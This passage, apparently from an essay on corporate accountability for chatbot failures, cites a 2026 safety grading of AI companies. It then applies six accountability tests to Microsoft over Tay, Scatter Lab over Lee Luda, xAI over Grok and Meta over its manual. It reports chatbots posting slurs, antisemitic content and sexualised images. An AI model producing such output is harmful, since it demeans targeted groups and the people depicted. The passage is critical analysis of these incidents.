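The Future of Life Institute relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. Meta received a D+ overall and a D− for current harms, while xAI received an F for both, partly because of Grok's sexualised images. The experts decided how much each indicator mattered, so another panel might well have graded differently. The institute also says it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. It still concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were an unreliable guide to what those companies did.

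### Six tests and four companies

Scores for a whole company are too broad to show whether it has answered for one bad character. Benoit's strategies and the scoring studies suggest six narrower questions:

1. Does the company state the cause in a form that outsiders can check? They can look for a quoted line of a prompt, but not for an unnamed "vulnerability".
2. Does it accept fault? Denial fails this test unless the company really is innocent.
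3. Did it act before journalists, regulators or a public outcry forced it to?
4. Did it change the design that critics objected to, and not just something easier to change?
5. Did the people harmed get a remedy, including those who never used the chatbot?
6. Can outsiders verify the repair?

The table applies these tests to Microsoft over Tay, Scatter Lab over Lee Luda, xAI over Grok's July 2025 posts, and Meta over its manual. "Unknown" means that the public evidence covered here cannot settle the question.

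| Company | Checkable cause | Fault accepted | Acted before pressure | Criticised design changed | Remedy | Verifiable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No. It never named the weakness | Partly. It admitted only a failure of foresight | Unknown. It acted within 16 hours, but perhaps because of the outcry | Partly. It withdrew Tay without saying the design was wrong | An apology, and no other known | Partly. Anyone could see that Tay was gone, but not how internal practice changed |
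| Scatter Lab | No. It has not disclosed how much abuse its data contained | Partly. It apologised for the slurs but disputed the privacy claims | No. It suspended Luda after privacy allegations | Partly. It promised to discard the data, but its checklist didn't reconsider the persona | A court awarded money to users who sued, and the company appealed. None known for the groups insulted | Partly. Users could test the new Luda. Unknown whether all the old data are gone |
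| xAI | Partly. It quoted three sentences, but the rest of the code is hidden | Yes, after Musk had first put some of the blame on users | Unknown. Only xAI can say when it noticed | Partly. It removed the old code, but a "politically incorrect" line came back | An apology and deleted posts, and no other known | Partly. It publishes prompts, but had left out a crucial line before |
| Meta | No. It never explained how its staff came to approve the passages | Partly. It called the passages on children an error and had no comment on race | No. It removed those passages after Reuters asked | Partly for children. Unknown for race since August 2025 | None known | No. It refused to release the new manual |

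The companies did worst on remedies. The lack of a single victim to pay, as with a slur against lesbians, is a weak excuse, because other remedies were available. Scatter Lab could have consulted lesbians about the new Luda and published what they said, and xAI could have sent a correction to everyone who had replied to Grok's antisemitic posts.

xAI does best on the first two tests, which may seem odd for a company with an F. The tests judge how a company answers for one incident, and a company can explain a failure well and then fail again. xAI's promises of May 2025, for instance, had proved inadequate by July. A repeat of the same fault is the one check on a repair that needs no cooperation from the company.

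In January 2026, xAI announced limits on Grok's image editing. The limits covered Grok's account on X, but the Future of Life Institute notes that people could still make sexualised pictures in the Grok app and post them on X. xAI's announcement was at least specific enough for outsiders to see what it left out, whereas they can't do the same for Meta's manual because Meta has stayed silent about it.

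Most of the unknowns in the table exist because the companies have chosen not to disclose the facts. Meta could publish its current rule on demeaning statements, xAI could release a log showing when its staff first noticed the posts, and Scatter Lab could let an auditor confirm what it deleted. Microsoft's motive for withdrawing Tay is an exception, because even the people who made the decision may not be sure how much the outcry influenced them. If outsiders treated every unknown as neutral, a secretive company would look better than one that disclosed an embarrassing fact. It is fairer to count an unknown against a company that could easily resolve it and has no good reason, such as users' privacy, to stay silent.
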